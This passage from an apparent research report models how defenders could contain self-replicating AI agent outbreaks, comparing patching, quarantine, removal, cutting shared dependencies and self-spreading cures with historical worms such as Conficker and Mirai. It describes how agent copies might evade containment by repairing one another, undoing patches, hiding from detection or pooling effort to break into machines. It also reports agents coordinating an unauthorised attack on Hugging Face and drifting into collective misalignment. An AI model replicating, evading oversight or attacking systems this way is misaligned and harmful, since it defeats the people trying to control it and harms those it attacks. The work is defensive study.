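Defenders could also wait for owners to replace their agents with a version that resists infection. If owners do this after two years on average, at random times, coverage takes 2.8 years to reach 75%. This estimate may be optimistic, since in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it infected. Replacement can also add infections, as it did when shops sold TV boxes with BADBOX already installed.

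### Slowing or blocking the spread

Quarantine that halves the spread lowers R0 to 2 and the critical coverage to 50%. Patching reaches 50% in about 81 days, even if 30% of agents never get the patch. But defenders can't safely lift the quarantine at that point. Even at 70% coverage, each copy makes 1.2 new ones without quarantine, compared with 0.6 with it. If any copies remain when the quarantine ends, the infection can climb back to 5,000.

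In the Mirai trial, quarantine helped the customers it reached, but the provider knew of only about a tenth of the infected addresses. Halving the spread would therefore require much better detection.

Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, are more pessimistic about containing infected machines. They calculate that containment on half of all hosts slows a worm at most twofold, and containment on 90% at most tenfold. In their model infected hosts never recover, so a slower worm still reaches every host eventually. In the example outbreak copies also disappear, so containment on just over 75% of agents would end it. Brumley and colleagues also point out that installing containment makes an owner no safer, which gives owners little reason to install it.

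Cutting a shared dependency can work faster. If every copy relies on the same hosted model and the operator refuses to serve them, no new copies appear and the number of existing ones halves every seven days. About 3,700 are left after 30 days, but if they find another model then, they need only ten days to get back to 37,500. Defenders cut off the whole GameOver Zeus botnet for good by closing every route to it. They missed some of the routes to TrickBot, which had new servers within days.

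Fixing hubs, the agents with the most contacts, first makes no difference in the example because every agent has the same number of contacts. Suppose instead that 10,000 agents coordinate the others and have ten times as many contacts, and that R0 is still 4. Those coordinators then account for 92% of the spread, and fixing 8,200 of them stops the outbreak, whereas defenders who choose agents at random still need to fix 75,000. The simulations of filters at large Internet providers support fixing hubs first, but the corporate email traffic, where defenders would have had to protect 87% of users, is evidence against relying on it.

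### Cures that spread themselves

Suppose defenders release 100 copies of a cure that spreads at 0.4 a day and permanently protects each agent it reaches. If it can enter infected agents as easily as open ones, it protects 75% of agents in 20 days. If it can't enter an agent until the infection clears naturally, reaching 75% takes about 80 days. That is still slightly faster than patching, and owners don't have to do anything.

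*Using Predators to combat Worms and Viruses* reports similarly favourable results from simulations of 800 to 1,600 machines, in which self-spreading cures distributed patches quickly without congesting the network. Cowpox, the cure Wu and colleagues tested, also suppressed infection in simulated agents. Welchia is the main evidence against such cures. It patched many machines, but it also disrupted the US Navy's network, and nobody could recall it.

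| Strategy | Requirement in the example | Speed | Main way of failing | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off removal | Every copy | Immediate | Missed copies regrow within weeks | Few, if deletion is safe |
| Continuing removal | Over 26% of remaining copies a day | 35 days at 45% a day | Effort falls short or stops | Constant cost and interruptions |
| Owner-installed patch | 75% of all agents | 90 days | Owners who never patch | Some broken installations |
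| New default | 75% of all agents | 13 days | Owners switch it off | Lost functions; a bad update reaches everyone |
| Waiting for replacement | 75% of all agents | 2.8 years | Old agents stay in use | Harm continues in the meantime |
| Quarantine | Spread cut by 75%, or by half with 50% patched | Immediate for detected copies | Poor detection; ending too early | Stops useful work |
| Cutting a shared dependency | Over 75% of agents depend on it | Immediate; up to 112 days for copies to disappear | Copies find a substitute | Other users may lose the service |
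| Fixing hubs first | 8% of agents, with the hubs described above | Depends on finding them | Wrong or incomplete map | Interrupts the busiest agents |
| Self-spreading cure | A way into other agents | 20 to 80 days | Infected agents shut it out | No consent; hard to stop or correct |

### Combining strategies

When measures work in different ways, their effects multiply. Quarantine lowers the reproduction number from 4 to 2. Removing an extra 10% of copies a day shortens the average life of a copy from ten days to about five, which lowers the reproduction number from 2 to 0.97. At that level the infection can no longer sustain itself, even if nobody patches.

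But a population that only just fails to replace itself shrinks very slowly. The next table shows the SIS model run forward from 75,000 copies. "Patching" has a half-life of 45 days and 30% of agents never receive it, "removal" deletes 10% of copies a day, and "quarantine" halves the spread. Every fix also deletes the copy on the agent that receives it.

| Measures | Can't sustain itself from | About one copy left after |
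|---|---|---|
| New default and removal | Day 6 | 2 months |
| Patching, quarantine and removal | Day 1 | 4 months |
| New default alone | Day 13 | 5 months |
| Patching and removal | Day 77 | 7½ months |
| Patching and quarantine | Day 81 | 11 months |
| Quarantine and removal | Day 1 | 4 years |
| Patching alone | Never | Never; about 5,000 remain |

A good default works better than most of the combinations. If changing the default isn't possible, the other three measures together end the outbreak about a month sooner than a good default would by itself, although none of the three could end it alone.

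The value of a one-off sweep depends heavily on its timing. Alone, a 99% sweep sets the outbreak back about 15 days. Once patching has reached its 70% ceiling under quarantine, the remaining copies shrink by only 4% a day, and the same sweep ends the outbreak about 115 days sooner. Removing 10% of 75,000 copies means removing 7,500 on the first day, so a team that can handle only 1,000 may have to start with a sweep anyway.

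Combining measures helps less when R0 is high. At an R0 of 21, the lower of the AgentWorm estimates, quarantine that halves the spread lowers the critical coverage only from 95% to just over 90%. If patching stops at 70%, defenders would have to cut the spread by 84% to stop the outbreak.

### What researchers have tested together

In the early 2000s, researchers compared combinations of defences against worms, almost entirely in simulations. Brumley and colleagues modelled all six pairs of four defences. The most promising pair combined protection installed in advance, which makes each attack less likely to succeed, with a fast patch or filter once a worm appears. The advance protection slows the worm until the patch or filter is ready. This pair did best even against a simulated worm that started with a list of every vulnerable machine. Brumley and colleagues left clean-up out of the comparison,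 but they expected defenders to add it to any of the strategies.

In *On Effectiveness of Defense Systems against Active Worms*, Chen, Gao and Ji simulated a worm like Code Red with 500,000 vulnerable machines and found less benefit from combining defences. One defence detected and isolated infected machines, and the other trapped the worm's connections at unused Internet addresses. Isolation covering 12.5% of vulnerable machines, together with about 131,000 trap addresses, did about as well as either defence alone at twice the strength, so combining them allowed each to be weaker but did not improve the result.

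In the example, cutting the spread by 75% would stop the infection, but combining two measures at half that strength isn't quite enough. Patching 37.5% of agents and cutting the spread by 37.5% leaves a reproduction number of 1.56, because the reductions multiply instead of adding. The shortfall is smaller for weak measures, since two 12.5% cuts combine to 23% instead of 25%. Chen and colleagues counted a defence as effective if the worm infected fewer than half of the vulnerable machines, so their figure of 25% patched is not the coverage needed to end an outbreak.

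Two defences can also interfere with each other. In *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues ran 600 simulations on a network of 1,000 machines behind 100 gateways. One defence limited how many new machines each host could contact outside its own part of the network. The other let gateways warn each other and start filtering. Against a fast worm that probed at random, the gateway defence alone stopped the worm only after it had infected about 80% of machines, while the two defences together kept it from getting established.

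But warnings alone did slightly better than the combination against a medium-speed worm. The gateways kept their filters on only while they detected attacks, and the limit on contacts kept them from detecting some. A slow worm stayed under the limit. A quarantine that hides an AI infection from the people looking for it could cause the same problem.

Other work treats patching as a race against the worm. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, studied servers that warn each other of a worm, filter its traffic and pass patches to the machines they serve. Success depends on the relative speeds of the worm, the warnings and the downloads. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* found that a fixed number of patch servers is too slow against a fast worm, because the number of infected machines grows exponentially and the servers' capacity does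 not. Patching can keep up if patched machines pass the patch on. *Phagocytes* (2011) cites an earlier analysis that found patching feasible if another measure limits the worm's speed. The same reasoning applies to combining patching with quarantine.

There is much less evidence for AI agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) compared a new defence with Cowpox in simulated groups. The new defence predicts which agents are infected and removes the harmful images. It brought infection back to zero within two or three rounds, even when more agents were infected at the start. The comparison doesn't show what the two defences would achieve together.

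Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, recommend combining training that makes agents better at resisting and correcting harmful behaviour with isolation that closes unintended channels between them. They write that researchers still need to compare training alone, isolation alone, both and neither. They also warn that making agents less likely to misbehave spontaneously makes outbreaks rarer but does not lower R0, so each outbreak would spread just as far.

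### When copies repair one another

If the 75,000 copies belong to groups of five that restore their missing members, a 99% sweep misses at least one copy in about 735 of the 15,000 groups. Those groups rebuild to about 3,700 copies, and the infection returns to 37,500 copies in ten days instead of 15. Restoration weakens continuing removal more than it weakens the sweep, because copies can return between one day's removals and the next. It also makes measures that disable a whole group at once, such as cutting a shared dependency, more attractive.

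Patching is also less effective if copies can undo it. In the example, it fails no matter how many agents are patched if copies manage to undo patches more than a quarter as often as they manage to infect unpatched agents.

A one-off sweep could be much more effective if copies cooperate to spread instead of repairing each other. In the SIS model, a small population grows at least as fast per copy as a large one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers agents that pool their work to break into new machines, so that a larger group succeeds more often. Below a critical size, such a population loses members faster than it gains them and dies out without further cleanup.

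They express the chance that N agents succeed as

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g),

where p₀ is the chance for a tested group of N₀ agents and g measures how much collaboration helps. The population grows only if p(N) exceeds the ratio of losses to the gains from a success. In one of their illustrations, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need to succeed 20% of the time to grow, and g is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463.

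If that applied to the example, a 99% sweep would fail because it leaves 750 copies, but a 99.4% sweep would succeed. Doubling g would lower the critical size to about 86 and raise the required sweep to 99.9%. Nobody knows the real value. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka note that its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

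Agents have already cooperated on this scale. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an outside investigation cited by Wu, Ying and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents drew in others that were already running, and nothing suggests that they installed copies of themselves.

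Agents can also change each other's behaviour by persuasion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that on some questions, fewer than 10% of agents could tip a population of 50 or more into a misaligned position, which could persist after those agents left. But *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) found that groups drifted back towards their earlier behaviour after researchers removed or replaced the adversaries, though some relapsed. If the tipping point in the example were 10%, patching 60% of agents would leave enough infected agents to persuade others, while patching 70% would not.

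### When copies change route or hide

If a worm can exploit two flaws and a patch fixes only one, the patch lowers the reproduction number from 4 to only about 2.6, even if every agent gets it. This assumes the patch efficacy of 0.36 calculated for the Toronto worm. Fixing hubs is also less effective, since each route may have different hubs. Quarantine and removal still work because they don't depend on how a copy got in. Combined with this weak patch on 70% of agents, they lower the reproduction number to 0.73.

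Hidden copies reverse that ranking. Suppose some new copies escape detection and last the full ten days. Each hidden copy makes four more, so if more than a quarter of new copies are hidden, removal fails however quickly defenders delete the rest. Quarantine has the same limit if defenders apply it only to agents they know are infected. Patches and defaults become the better choices because defenders can apply them to every agent without knowing which are infected.

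Detection could easily be that poor, as it was when researchers mapped the Sality botnet. Tests on ordinary work can also miss agents that would spread an infection. Wu, Ying and colleagues gave four models 20 ordinary tasks each and saw harmful actions in 0–5% of the tasks. When the models had to continue another agent's half-finished harmful work, they carried out the harm in 40–95% of cases.

If defenders don't know whether copies repair each other, change route or hide, the safest first choice is a default that blocks reinfection by any route and that agents can't turn off. Cutting a shared dependency comes next, and one-off removal should come last unless there is good evidence for a critical size.

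### What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, a fix existed early, and the difficulty was getting it to enough hosts. Microsoft had released patches before Code Red, Blaster and Conficker appeared, and a single reply could delete PlugX. The hosts that stayed vulnerable were mostly ones nobody was looking after, such as office PCs running unnoticed web servers, old factory controllers, rarely opened browsers and unplugged flash drives.

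Large, lasting declines in infections usually followed a change that didn't depend on each owner deciding to fix the problem. Windows 3.1 crashed until people removed their file viruses, and the GameOver Zeus operation cut off almost every infected machine at once. Campaigns that relied on telling owners what to do worked less well. Conficker declined no faster in countries with national clean-up programmes, and emails to Mirai victims made no detectable difference.

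The cases differ most in speed. The example outbreak doubles about 19 times during one 45-day patch half-life, so patching has time to affect it. Code Red at its fastest would have doubled about 2,800 times in the same period, and only blocking that was already in place or started within hours could have prevented most infections. Conficker and PlugX lasted long enough for slow fixes to matter, but they spread to many places that never got those fixes.

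Outbreaks also differ in whether anyone restarts copies after defenders remove them. Nobody was rebuilding Conficker while it declined, but TrickBot, Emotet and most of the other botnets had operators who could rebuild them from nothing. In the example, if somebody restarted ten copies a day after defenders had patched 70% of agents, and defenders kept up both quarantine and removal, about 70 copies would be running at any time. That number would fall to zero only if the restarts stopped.
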